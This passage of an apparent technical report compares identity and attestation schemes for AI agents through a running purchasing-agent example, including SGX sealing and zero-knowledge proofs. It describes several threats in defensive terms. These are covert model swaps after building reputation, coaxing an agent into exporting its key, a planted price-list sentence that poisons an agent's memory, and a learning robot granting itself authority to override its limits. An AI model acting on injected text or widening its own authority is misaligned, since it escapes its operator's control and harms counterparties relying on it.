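The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, both for a single pair of agents and for fifty pairs running at once. Registering a DID would have cost about $0.88 at average prices.

The overnight swap would probably pass every one of these checks. The issuer tested the model when it issued the credential, and the supplier does not repeat the test. A newer model can summarise a text and call a hashing tool as well as the old one did, and if the wholesaler has kept the agent's memory, the context hash will match too. Like the trade association's certificate for handling invoices, the credential would remain valid after the model it describes was replaced. Xu and colleagues do not require the controller to replace the credential after an update, and they set no rule for a change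 of owner. A new owner would need the administrative key, and the credentials about the agent's origin would then name the wrong controller.

Running the watermark test at the time of the order would make the scheme more useful to the supplier. The detection program is public by design, so in principle the supplier could run the test itself whenever the agent sends it enough text, but an order for packaging may be too short.

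KYA-OS, formerly called MCP-I, also combines DIDs with credentials, but uses them to add identity to MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools and data. The agent presents its DID and a signed delegation from the person or firm it acts for, which sets out what it may do. The delegation refers to the DID, so changing the model does not affect it. A new owner would have to issue a new delegation.

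### A subject that survives every change

The schemes so far do not state whether an updated agent counts as the same agent, but *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. This open-source identity system, published in September 2026 by the Singapore company Trantor Labs, gives each person and each long-lived agent a permanent record called an ActorIdentity. Keys, client programs and login sessions attach to this record, and replacing any of them does not create a new identity. Updating the agent's runtime doesn't either, and that would presumably include changing its model.

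Ten rules define the scheme. Under one, an actor stays the same when its credential changes. Another prevents current data from altering the attribution of past events, so an operator that edits an agent's profile today cannot make last year's logins appear to belong to someone else. The system must also never give a retired identifier to another agent, a guarantee that domain names do not offer.

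Wang and colleagues also distinguish identity continuity from authentication trust continuity. Identity continuity means that the system is still dealing with the same actor after a change. Authentication trust continuity means that a verifier may still rely on an earlier login. After a runtime update, identity continuity holds automatically, but authentication trust continuity depends on the rules the parties have agreed. The supplier could therefore recognise the agent and still ask it to authenticate again before accepting order 201.

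SoulAuth defines identity so that it stays constant through any runtime change. This makes sense for records and audits, which mainly need to attribute each action to the right account. It is much less useful to the supplier, because the identity doesn't show when the runtime has changed. None of the ten rules covers a change of owner. Wang and colleagues also report that their first public release only partly conforms to their design, with gaps in how it handles credentials and, more seriously, in how it ties past events to the permanent record.

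### Identities inside one organisation

Companies had to name programs long before they had AI agents. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming them, calls each running program a workload and gives it a name such as spiffe://wholesaler.example/purchasing. The company's identity server checks facts about the program, such as the machine and service account it uses, then issues a certificate that is often valid for about an hour. The program gets a new key with each certificate. Nobody needs to link these keys, because anyone who trusts the identity server can check each certificate separately.

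An agent's SPIFFE name identifies its role in the company's systems. The wholesaler can change the model and keep the name, unless it includes the model in the name or in the facts that the server checks. A buyer of the agent would normally run it under the buyer's own domain, so the name would change. Several drafts on agent identity have been submitted to the IETF. One from 2026 treats agents as ordinary workloads that can use the identifiers and access tokens companies already have. Anyone can submit a draft, so it does not commit the IETF to anything.

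Microsoft takes a similar approach with Entra Agent ID, an extension of the directory where many companies keep their staff accounts. Each agent has its own entry, which stays the same when the agent's model is replaced, and a human sponsor who is responsible for it. The entry has no password or key of its own. Software gets short-lived tokens for the agent through a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials and can serve many agents, so replacing the credentials affects every agent made from that blueprint. A company can appoint a new sponsor, but the entry exists only in that company's directory, so a buyer of the agent would have to create a new one.

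Some people doubt whether an agent should keep an identity for long. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, NIST, the US standards agency, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its current task. Alan Chan and colleagues had already proposed, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), giving a very short-lived ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session with a model. People dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up related information, such as safety certifications.

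Under that proposal, a model update needs no special handling, because the next session gets a new ID anyway and the information attached to it can name the new model. The supplier could look up what it is dealing with on each order, but it would need something else, most likely the wholesaler's own name, to connect order 201 with the previous 200. SoulAuth sensibly reserves separate identities for agents that others must recognise later, and lets a program that exists for one request use the identity of the application that started it. The purchasing agent clearly needs its own identity, because it buys on credit.

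| Scheme | What the name refers to | Who controls the keys | Is the model in the record? | After a model update | After a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A numbered token | The token's owner, who appoints a separate wallet for the agent | No field for it | Nothing changes | Number and feedback pass to the buyer; the contract clears the wallet |
| Signed A2A card | An agent at a web address | Whoever signs the card, usually the operator | No field for it | The card stays valid | Whoever gets the domain can publish a new card and key |
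| Agent Name Service | One version of a provider's agent | The operator, with a certificate for the name | Only through the version number | New name, if the operator raises the version | The provider's part of the name no longer fits |
| AgentDID | A DID registered on a blockchain | The controller has the administrative key, the agent the operational key | Yes, in a credential that an issuer checks once | The old credential passes until it expires | No rule |
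| KYA-OS | A DID, with a delegation from a person or firm | The agent signs, under the delegation | The delegation does not depend on it | The delegation stays valid | The new owner must issue a new delegation |
| SoulAuth | A permanent record of an actor | The agent has credentials that the operator can replace | Not part of the identity | Same identity; verifiers may ask for new proof | No rule |
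| SPIFFE | A program's place in a company's systems | The company's identity server issues short-lived certificates | Only if the company adds it | Usually nothing changes | New name under the buyer's domain |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An entry in a company's directory | The company, through a shared blueprint | Not part of the identity | Nothing changes | The buyer creates a new entry |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | One instance, such as a chat session | Depends on the implementation | Can be in the attached information | The next session has a new ID anyway | The next session has a new ID anyway |

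## Should the key follow the operator, the weights or the configuration?

Microsoft keeps an agent's directory entry when its model changes, while the Agent Name Service gives each version of an agent its own name. The designers disagree about which part of an agent must stay the same for its identity to persist, and anyone who issues a signing key must make the same choice. The key follows the operator if the wholesaler keeps one key for everything it runs, and follows the weights if the wholesaler must get a new key whenever it changes the model. The supplier needs to know which rule applies, because an unchanged key shows only that the part the key follows hasn't changed.

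Otsuka and colleagues, who separate four kinds of identity, also compare how each is proved and how long it lasts:

| Type | What it refers to | Usual evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, architecture and training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until someone retrains the model |
| Agent | One configured deployment, with its prompt, persona and tools | Agent card, hash of the prompt | A session or task |
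| Workload | One running process | SPIFFE certificate | Briefly |
| Delegated | Permission from a person or organisation | Access token | As long as the permission |

They warn that confusing these types leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. Two deployments of the same weights share one model identity even if they behave differently. A workload certificate shows that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but does not guarantee what it will do next.

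A key that followed the workload would change at every restart. That suits SPIFFE, where a company's own server vouches for each new key, but it wouldn't help a supplier connect order 201 with order 1. The serious candidates are the operator (who delegates the authority), the weights, the configuration, and a lasting core of identity record, memory and code, which is not in the table. Otsuka and colleagues limit an agent's identity to one session or task, whereas Zhao and Zhao want it to outlast any model.

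### Operator, weights or configuration

The argument for the operator is mostly legal. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) compares making the agent itself liable, which would require the law to treat it as a person, with treating it as a tool of a particular person or organisation. The paper considers only the tool model workable at present, because AI has no legal status and the law of agency attributes an agent's acts to its principal. If order 201 goes unpaid, the supplier will sue the wholesaler. The wholesaler also chose the new model, so it can fairly be held responsible for the results.

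Lin and colleagues still think a key alone is too weak, because holding one doesn't establish who operates the agent or which program it runs.

Supporters of a key that follows the weights worry that someone could register a valid DID, earn a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one, a fraud described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026). If the key follows the operator, every signature stays valid after the swap. If the identity depends on a hash of the weights, the new model has no claim to the old reputation. The weights also appear to shape much of what a counterparty experiences, since two Claude models accepted different prices in Andon Labs' simulation.

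Publishing a hash of the model is not enough to show which model an agent is running. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends including a hash of the model's core parameters and the software version in the agent's identity records. According to Otsuka and colleagues, any change to the model then invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues disagree. They call the hash inert metadata that an outside issuer vouches for, and an attacker who compromises the issuer can get a swapped model approved. Their argument is stronger, because nothing in a DID document compares the hash with the file that is running.

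Their own remedy is to measure the agent's performance while it works and compare it with what the registered model should produce. This needs no issuer or special hardware, but it catches a swap only if the new model scores differently. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, reports an example of this limit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 of its test items. A richer test might distinguish them, but any fixed test can detect only differences in the behaviour it covers.

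The main argument for having the key follow the configuration is that two agents with the same weights can have very different jobs. OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to a user's accounts, assumes that the program does what the user intended. Goswami (2025) argues in *Agentic JWT* that an AI agent may not, because its reasoning varies and it can follow instructions hidden in its input. Goswami therefore derives the agent's identity from a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. Goswami's IETF submission, *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), calls this hash the agent's "cryptographic identity" and has a server issue access tokens based on it. If someone secretly added a tool to the purchasing agent, its hash would no longer match the one on record.

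Lin and colleagues do something similar with the agent's code. The owner publishes a commitment to the program, roughly a hash of it, as the agent's identifier. When the agent acts, its software produces a mathematical proof that this program turned this input into this output. The supplier can check the proof in milliseconds without seeing the program. However, if the program runs on the wholesaler's machine and uses a rented model on the provider's machine, a proof about the program wouldn't by itself cover the model, because the model's replies reach the program as input.

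### A core that outlives the model

The model and the program that drives it largely determine what an agent can do at any given moment, but over months Zhao and Zhao count only the identity record, the memory and the "body" of code, prompts and tools as the agent. These parts can change too, as long as somebody with authority approves the change and the records show which version came before. Zhao and Zhao write that "copying memory does not copy authority," so a second copy of all three on another server has no right to act as the agent.

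A move to a new model, machine or chat service has to satisfy six conditions, which Zhao and Zhao call invariants. Three are the version rules for a pure migration, which cover the identity record, the memory and the body and allow exceptions only with separate approval. The other three are:

- At most one cooperating copy has the authority to act for the agent.
- Gains and losses of tools or abilities are visible, and they don't count as changes of identity.
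- The names of the new model, machine or chat account do not replace the agent's own name.

The condition about names guards against a fresh session giving the name of the model or the chat account when someone asks who it is, a fault that is easy to overlook.

The wholesaler would move the purchasing agent in six steps. It would first stop new work and block the old copy from acting. It would then save a checkpoint of the memory, version numbers and open orders, and check that the new installation can support all of these. Next, it would connect the new model and credentials and load the saved state into a fresh session. Finally, it would run health checks, give the new copy sole authority and let it resume the open orders.

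Zhao and Zhao tried this with Enoch, their own open-source agent software. They moved one agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and later from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its records through all of these changes. It had no unfinished work at the time, so they ran a separate test in which a two-stage calculation was started on a laptop and finished correctly on a desktop.

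In a more controlled study, Zhao and Zhao moved agents from Codex to Muse, another AI assistant, and back. Codex computed a subtotal, and the software paused the task. The Muse installation then multiplied the subtotal and added a marker to the agent's memory. A new Codex installation had to recall the result and the markers from both earlier stages. A qualifying run, five ordinary round trips and five comparison runs that never left Codex all succeeded at the first attempt. In another run, Zhao and Zhao killed the program that was waiting for Muse's reply. The task recovered from its checkpoint and finished once, and the software rejected an answer to the abandoned request. All fourteen installations that had handed over an agent blocked attempts to restart it.

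This is good evidence that an operator can carry an agent's records across, at least in this one system. A person relayed the requests to Muse by hand, and Zhao and Zhao don't know which model Muse was using. They don't claim equivalent behaviour, and write that "an authorized successor may behave differently." The tasks could hardly have shown equivalence, because a sum has one right answer and two models with very different habits as buyers would both pass. *Identity Is More Than Recall* measures behaviour more closely, but it compares separately installed agents and doesn't follow one agent through a move.

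Zhao and Zhao also say little about keys that a counterparty could check. They treat credentials as private data, which the new machine may get from its own store, and have a human custodian release secrets unless the custodian delegates the task. So in practice the operator would hold a key that follows the core. Unlike an operator-wide key, it would belong to a single agent.

### Five cases

Suppose the wholesaler swaps the model, then edits the prompt, then sells the agent to a competitor along with its memory and settings. Suppose also that a thousand other operators use the same model, and that the wholesaler has a second agent on that model, which buys pallets. For each rule, applied strictly, the table shows the mistake the supplier would make if it trusted the key.

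| Case | Key follows the operator | Key follows the weights | Key follows the configuration | Key follows the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | Same key; supplier misses the new model | New key; a known customer looks like a stranger | New key if the hash covers the model; otherwise supplier misses the swap | Same key; supplier misses the new model |
| Prompt edit | Same key; supplier misses the edit | Same key; supplier misses the edit | New key; a corrected typing error looks like a new agent | Same key; supplier misses the edit unless it sees the body's version |
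| Sale | New key; right about who pays, but the agent's own record is lost | Same key; supplier misses the new debtor | Same key if the buyer keeps the settings; supplier misses the new debtor | Same key; supplier misses the new debtor |
| A thousand operators on one model | Separate keys; no mistake | One key; good and bad payers look like one customer | Separate keys, except for operators with identical settings | Separate keys; no mistake |
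| Two agents of one operator | One key; supplier can't tell them apart | One key; supplier can't tell them apart | Separate keys if the settings differ | Separate keys; no mistake |

For a supplier that extends credit, the most serious of these mistakes is failing to notice that an agent has been sold, because a firm with an unknown payment record now owes the money. Only the operator's key reliably shows who the debtor is. Zhao and Zhao's list of operations does not include a sale, and a buyer could present one as an ordinary move to a new machine.

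The key cannot be based on the weights alone, because the thousand operators would share it and one customer's unpaid bills would damage everyone else's record. The wholesaler can easily fix the confusion between its two agents by giving each its own key under the company's identifier. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, sensibly requires in such arrangements that a delegate's permissions never exceed the delegator's.

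Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that any such rule can support a reputation. They describe an agent as an assemblage of parts that its operator can replace or copy at will. They then list eight conditions for a working reputation system:

- The rated party persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
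- Both the party and its community remember past dealings.
- Others can observe what it does.
- Sanctions hurt it.
- A new identity costs something.
- Onlookers learn from what happens to others.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the fact that people have bodies, which persist, suffer and resist copying. Their argument works well against a key that follows the weights or the configuration, because neither suffers when a customer leaves. It is weaker against the operator's key, because a limited company, though it has no body, loses money when suppliers cut it off, and its owners need time and money to start another. The operator's key does fail the condition that past behaviour predicts future behaviour when that behaviour came from a model that has since been replaced. So the supplier can rely more safely on the wholesaler's record of paying its bills than on the agent's record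 of handling deliveries sensibly.

### Why weights can't keep a secret

Even a supplier that cares only about the model could not get a signature from the weights. Signing depends on a secret that only one party has, and weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. If a developer hid a private key in the file, every copy would contain it, and if the key were calculated from the weights, anyone with the file could repeat the calculation. With a rented model, only the provider has the file, so the provider could sign for all thousand operators and none of them could sign for itself.

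A hash of the weights doesn't prevent impersonation, because it is public and an impostor can copy it into their own documents. Otsuka and colleagues add that copies of a model are cryptographically indistinguishable, so nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

Putting the private key in the model's prompt would be worse, because the model might reveal it to a stranger who asked in the right way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticizes today's agents for having exportable secrets behind controls that "the agent itself can be talked out of." It proposes keeping keys in hardware and having trusted software outside the model choose which service each key is for. The wholesaler already does part of this, because ordinary software signs order 201 with a key from the operator's storage.

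### Why a key can't change with every edit

Correcting a typo in the prompt changes a configuration hash as completely as rewriting every instruction would, so the supplier cannot tell from the two hashes how similar the prompts were. If the 200 orders had arrived at four a week and the wholesaler had edited the prompt every week, no key tied to the configuration would have signed more than four of them.

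This also weakens the incentive to behave well. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund on when people who help strangers for the sake of their reputation can keep doing so. The condition is

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to whoever gets the help. If a favour costs 1 and is worth 4, q must exceed 1/4. Weekly key changes push q towards zero, because few counterparties will have dealt with the current key. A dishonest operator could also get a clean record by adding a space to its prompt.

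Qin and colleagues make a similar complaint about identities based on a hash of the weights or the code, citing Lin and colleagues' system as an example. They write that "the first field update breaks" such an identity. They are just as critical of a bare name, which survives every change "precisely because it certifies nothing about what it names."

### One name and a list of versions

The two complaints point to a layered design. The wholesaler gives the purchasing agent a permanent identifier, controls it with the company's own keys, and uses them to sign a list of the versions it has run:

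| Version | Model | Prompt | Tools | Previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | H(prompt 1) | H(tools 1) | none |
| 2 | Model A | H(prompt 2) | H(tools 1) | H(entry 1) |
| 3 | Model B | H(prompt 2) | H(tools 1) | H(entry 2) |

Each order includes the version number of the agent that placed it. When order 201 arrives, the supplier checks the signature as before and then looks up version 3, which has a new model but the same prompt and tools. The supplier can ship on the old terms or ask for payment in advance until it has seen a few more orders.

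This handles the five cases better than any single rule. A model swap or a prompt edit adds an entry to the version list under the same name. After an open sale, the supplier sees a new controller next to the old version list. The thousand operators have separate identifiers whose version lists include the same model, and the wholesaler's two agents have separate identifiers under one company.

Several designers have proposed something similar. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that gives each agent a random 96-bit number, links it to an accountable owner, and stores a hash of the agent's description on a blockchain. Because the number is random, no update can make it inaccurate. On a forum for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, another developer in a discussion started by rowanseerwald proposed a permanent ID, a signed identity document, a hashed profile of the model, prompt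 and tools, a signed list of permissions, and a log. If the hash changed, that would count as "explicit identity evolution, not silent drift."

Qin and colleagues have the most developed version, in which the operator writes a contract that sets out the agent's purpose, what it must not do, how much authority it has and who may update it. A hash of the contract is the agent's public identity. Changes that stay within the contract, such as learning from experience, go into a signed log, and the hash stays the same. A change that widens the contract needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash, which goes on a public record. For the purchasing agent, rewording a greeting would only be logged, while raising the €20,000 limit would need a signature.

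Software between the agent and the outside world blocks any action that the contract doesn't allow. Qin and colleagues tested several kinds of this software against 32 disguised attacks. Software that checked only the names of actions let through 75%, two better methods let through 50% and 25%, and a method that traced what each action did let through none. The test used a restricted set of actions, and Qin and colleagues concede that perfect tracing is impossible for arbitrary programs. They also disclose that they built the systems they describe, and they know of no trial that has followed one robot through its whole working life.

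Their rule may miss the overnight swap. It requires a signature for a new model supplier but appears to treat an update from the existing supplier as a change within the contract. A move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7, which bargained much harder in Andon Labs' simulation, would then appear in the log but leave the public identity unchanged.

### What the list leaves unsolved

A list of hashes shows the supplier that the prompt has changed but not how. The wholesaler won't publish a prompt that contains its price limits. A supplier notified of every edit will soon stop reading the notices, and the people who sign the entries may grow careless too. Qin and colleagues warn that a signature "demanded too often degrades into ritual" and suggest a lighter form of approval for routine changes. But the wholesaler and its supplier may disagree about which changes are routine.

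The list also can't show which copy of the agent placed an order. A thief with the agent's files and key can sign as version 3, just as the real agent does. The records won't show a sale if the wholesaler quietly hands its keys to the buyer along with the agent. The identifier also needs a link to a real company so that the supplier knows whom to sue. Lin and colleagues require owners to pass a real-person check before registering an agent, but a firm that passes can still misuse its keys. Qin and colleagues leave open who should govern the operator.

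The most serious gap is that the entries may be false. As operator, the wholesaler declares them itself, as with the hashes in Merlini Ferrão's proposal, so it can omit an update or name the wrong model. It may also make an honest mistake, because a provider can change a rented model without changing its name. Zhao and Zhao had the same problem in their tests. Their record that Claude Opus 5 was running came from the client software, with no independent confirmation from the provider's machines. The supplier could test the agent's behaviour, but a swap can easily escape such a test, as Qin and colleagues' 24 identical answers show. Stronger evidence would have to come from something the wholesaler can't edit, such as hardware that signs a measurement of the software it has loaded.

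## How can a key be tied to a measured configuration?

The wholesaler can run the agent's software on a processor that records what it has loaded and signs the record so that outsiders can check it. This is called remote attestation. A common version is Intel's SGX, which puts a program in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing.

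Suppose the purchasing agent's software runs in an enclave on the wholesaler's server, and the supplier wants to check it before accepting order 201:

1. The operating system copies the program into the enclave piece by piece.
2. The processor hashes each piece as it goes in. When loading ends, it keeps the final hash in a register called MRENCLAVE, which *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* describes as an identity of the enclave's code and data.
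3. The program starts and generates a signing key pair inside the enclave.
4. The supplier sends a random number, so that the wholesaler can't answer with an old report.
5. The program asks the processor for a report and supplies a hash of its public key and the random number to go in it. The processor fills in MRENCLAVE itself, so the program can't misstate it.
6. Intel's software on the same machine turns the report into a signed "quote", whose certificate leads back to Intel.
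7. The supplier checks the signature and the random number, then compares MRENCLAVE with the value it expects.

If everything matches, the supplier knows that this program generated the key pair on a genuine SGX processor. As long as the program never releases the private key, a valid signature on an order shows that this program signed it.

The expected value is useful only if somebody has examined the program it identifies. The supplier could rebuild the program from published source code and hash the result, or the trade association could audit the program and publish its hash. If the wholesaler provides the value, the comparison shows only that the program is the one the wholesaler named.

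MRENCLAVE also covers only what the processor loaded before the program started. If the program then reads its system prompt from a file, the wholesaler can edit the file without changing MRENCLAVE. The developer can make such edits detectable by having the program hash the prompt, tool list and settings and include the result in the report. Attestation then covers only the parts of the configuration that the developer included.

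### Sealing the key to the software

When the server restarts, the enclave's memory disappears, and the private key with it. The program therefore saves the key to disk in encrypted form, which Intel calls sealing. The processor calculates the encryption key, or seal key, partly from a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture that, according to Intel, even Intel doesn't know. The developer chooses which of the enclave's two identities also goes into the calculation. Without smaller ingredients such as version numbers, the two options are:

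seal key = KDF(chip secret, MRENCLAVE)

seal key = KDF(chip secret, MRSIGNER)

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same inputs and an unrelated key from any others. Intel's *Video Series* explains that under the MRENCLAVE policy only the exact enclave that sealed the data can open it, on the same computer, while the MRSIGNER policy ties the seal key to the developer's signing key on that computer. MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed the program, normally its developer.

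Suppose the developer releases version 2 of the agent's program. Under MRENCLAVE, version 2 has a different hash and therefore a different seal key, so it can't open the file that holds the agent's private key and has to generate a new key. The wholesaler can keep the agent's identifier by publishing a rotation if it stored the rotation key somewhere else. The supplier sees the key change and has a reason to ask for a new quote.

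The developer could instead write version 1 so that it hands the private key to its successor. But version 1 can't contain the hash of a program that doesn't exist yet, so it would need a looser rule, such as accepting any program signed by the same developer, which is very close to the MRSIGNER policy.

Under MRSIGNER, version 2 opens the file and continues with the same private key. The supplier won't notice the update unless it asks for another quote. This is convenient for the wholesaler, but anyone with the developer's signing key can release a version that opens the file and copies out the private key. If the wholesaler bought the program from a software company, it depends on that company to protect the signing key.

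Swapping the model may not affect the key under either policy. If the wholesaler rents the model and the program reads the model's name from a settings file, both MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER stay the same.

### Who controls the list of approved versions?

Both policies also tie the key to one processor, so the key is lost if the server breaks. A key-release service avoids this by keeping the key elsewhere and sending it to any enclave that qualifies. Anjuna's *Identifying the software in Intel® SGX*, documentation for a product that runs programs in enclaves, describes a secret manager that provides a secret only to an enclave with a valid quote.

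The service can keep a list of approved MRENCLAVE values. To update the agent, the wholesaler adds version 2's hash to the list and starts version 2 on any suitable machine. Version 2 sends its quote, and the service returns the agent's existing key in encrypted form. The wholesaler then removes version 1 from the list. The agent keeps the same key through the update, without making it available to every program the developer might sign.

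The supplier's assurance now depends on who can edit the list. If the wholesaler can edit it, the wholesaler can add a program that copies out the key or signs whatever it receives, so the list gives the supplier much less protection against the wholesaler. The list still protects the wholesaler against a thief who copies the agent's directory, because the copied files no longer include a usable key.

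The trade association could control the list, but then every urgent repair would wait for its approval. A reasonable compromise is to require signatures from both the wholesaler and the association, and to put a hash of each new list in the agent's key event log. The supplier could then see when the list changed, even though the key stayed the same.

Removing a version from the list stops it from getting the key again but does not delete a copy it already has. After removing a version with a security flaw, the wholesaler should also rotate the key. The service is also a target, because anyone who breaks into it may get the keys of every agent it serves.

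### Proving which program ran

Hardware attestation requires the supplier to trust the chipmaker and to assume that the wholesaler, which houses the server, has not broken into the chip. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) lists compromises like Foreshadow, an attack on SGX, as the weakness of agents that rely on secure hardware for their identity. Lin and colleagues avoid this dependence on hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs that show which program ran without revealing its private inputs.

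Lin and colleagues call their scheme BAID, short for Binding Agent ID. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, give this formula for the identifier:

BAID = H(CP ‖ H(Config) ‖ UserID ‖ s)

The symbol ‖ joins the inputs before hashing. CP is the commitment to the program. Config can include a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the prompt template, the tool permissions and a safety policy. UserID stands for the responsible person or firm, and s is a random number.

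Changing any of these inputs produces a different BAID, so the scheme also needs a way to connect versions. Zhang and colleagues use the rule

C(v+1) = H(C(v) ‖ Δ(v+1) ‖ σ(v+1)),

where C(v) is the commitment for version v, Δ(v+1) is a digest of the update and σ(v+1) is the user's or operator's signature. If the wholesaler rewrites the prompt for version 3, it calculates Δ(3), signs the update and combines both with C(2) to get C(3). A supplier that already has C(2) can ask for the digest and signature and repeat the calculation. As in a key event log, the wholesaler can't later drop version 2 from the history.

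The wholesaler needs to publish only the latest commitment and a short summary of the versions, and can store the older material for audits and disputes. In the smart contracts built by Lin and colleagues, only the agent's owner can record an update. Recording one uses 128,837 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, compared with 507,763 for registering an agent.

The chain shows which updates the wholesaler approved, but a separate proof has to show which version is running. In Lin and colleagues' system, the first proof shows that a scan of the operator's face matches a stored template. The second shows that the local configuration has the hash recorded on the blockchain. For each of the agent's turns, the software then proves that it checked the previous proof, received the model's reply over an authentic connection and processed it with the registered program. Because each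 proof covers the one before, the supplier needs to check only the last.

A thief who has the agent's signing key but runs a different program can't produce these proofs. The face check is less convincing because it proves only that two matching sets of measurements exist, not that either came from a camera. A thief who copied the whole directory would have the stored template and could apparently submit it as the new scan. An agent that places orders at night also has no operator present to scan.

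On an Apple M1 computer, Lin and colleagues took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 to prove the configuration and 38 to 40 to prove each of three turns, or about 160 seconds in total. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. The proof grew from 238 to 1,236 kilobytes over these steps, although they predict a constant size in the paper's appendix.

Zhang and colleagues tested the workflow on three styles of agent, with 30 runs per setting. Lengthening the chain from 1 proof to 32 had little effect, and the last proof took 39 to 48 seconds to generate and 67 to 75 milliseconds to check. Increasing the data from 1 to 16 kilobytes had a much larger effect, raising the time to generate a proof from about 50 seconds to between 180 and 190. If that growth stayed linear, 100 kilobytes of correspondence and order history would take about 15 minutes.

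This might be acceptable for an agent that places a few orders a week, but not for one that answers customers. Zhang and colleagues think that routinely proving every step of a model's reasoning takes too much computation. They propose checking the program and configuration at startup, producing audit evidence from a log at intervals, and generating a full proof only in a dispute. Their tests and those by Lin and colleagues measured how much computation the proofs need, so the scheme's security has been argued for but not tested.

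### Calculating the weights from the key

A key calculated from the weights would not stay secret. Suzuki does the reverse and calculates the weights from the key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is the agent's private key, tag is a fixed label, W is the full set of weights and HKDF is a standard key derivation function. When the agent registers on Solana, a public blockchain, its host computer proves that the public key and a hash of W both come from the same private key. Solana stores the public key and the hash.

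At every later step, the host proves that it ran the network from the last recorded state with weights matching the stored hash, and it signs the new state. The Solana program accepts the step only if the proof, signature, previous state and hash all agree.

The signature keeps out anyone without the key. The check on the weights guards against the operator, who has the key and could otherwise replace the model without telling anyone. The program rejected a step that Suzuki had calculated with different weights. It also rejected an old proof and a signature from the wrong key. Suzuki scripted all these attacks while holding the agents' keys. In a separate run on Solana's test network, an agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days without a rejection. Generating a proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card.

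But the network has only 416 weights, and they are effectively random because they are calculated from a key. A model that can negotiate with suppliers gets its weights from training, and no practical search would find a private key that happened to produce such a model. Suzuki expects proving time to grow roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic, and a language model with seven billion weights would have about 17 million times as many weights as this network.

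The design does allow one kind of update:

W(new) = HKDF(sk, label ‖ n ‖ r)

The number n counts the updates, and r is a value that the key holder has already signed. A proof shows that the old and new weights both come from the same private key. Suzuki acknowledges that this is not learning, and that the key holder could try many values of r and choose the weights it likes best.

The private key sits unencrypted on one computer, and Suzuki provides no way to recover an agent if the key is stolen. An owner using KERI could switch to a new key and keep the agent, whereas with Suzuki a new key would mean different weights, so the owner would have to start again with a different agent. This is a serious disadvantage for a business that expects to replace both keys and models.

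| Design | What it ties to the key or identifier | After an update to the agent's program | After the provider changes a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing to MRENCLAVE | The exact program | The new version needs a new key | Same key |
| Sealing to MRSIGNER | The developer | Same key | Same key |
| Key-release service | Every program on the list | Same key, once the new version is on the list | Same key |
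| BAID | Program, configuration and responsible user | New commitment, linked to the old one | The proof still passes |
| Weights calculated from the key | The weights | The Solana program rejects proofs from the new version | Does not apply, because the host runs the model |

### What the measurement leaves out

The wholesaler can include a hash of the model's weights in a BAID configuration only if it has the weights file. For rented models, Lin and colleagues prove that a reply came from a particular server, such as api.openai.com, but the provider can switch models behind that address without invalidating the proof.

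The wholesaler could use the same technique to prove which model name the provider's reply contained. This would improve on the wholesaler's own version list, since the provider has little reason to mislead a packaging supplier. But the name can stay the same when the model changes, so the supplier would get a real measurement only if the provider ran the model on attested hardware and shared the quotes.

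Memory is also hard to measure. Suzuki recounts an incident at Spore.fun, a project whose agents run in secure hardware, in which internet trolls repeated a phrase until an agent began to echo it. The trolls needed no access to the secure hardware. The purchasing agent could read a price list containing the sentence "this supplier requires payment before delivery", store it as a fact and start paying early. The hashes of its program and prompt would not change. Including the memory in the measurement would not help much, because the hash would change after every order.

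An agent that learns creates the same problem on a larger scale. Qin and colleagues cite ASPIRE, an NVIDIA research system that writes new robot skills from records of its own attempts and keeps those that pass its tests. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no human involved. An attestation from the first day would accurately describe the software loaded that day but reveal almost nothing about the skills learned since.

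The operator could attest the agent again after each change. Qin and colleagues object that "freshness of state is not continuity of identity", since new reports don't establish that they all concern the same agent. They are right about attestation alone, but a permanent identifier with a version list would connect the reports. The harder problem is the length of that list, since a learning agent would add an entry each time it learned something.

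Learning can also extend what an agent is willing to do without anyone's approval. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot learns that a glass shelf bends and that it should grip lower, which is harmless. But if it generalises this into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain, it has given itself new authority.

Training the limits into the model worked poorly when Qin and colleagues tried it. Three small open models became more cautious in general without reliably applying the specific rule. The rule made no difference with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because both already made sensible choices on the test. A test with only 14 scenarios can't show that training never works, but the results support their decision to enforce the contract with separate software that checks each action.

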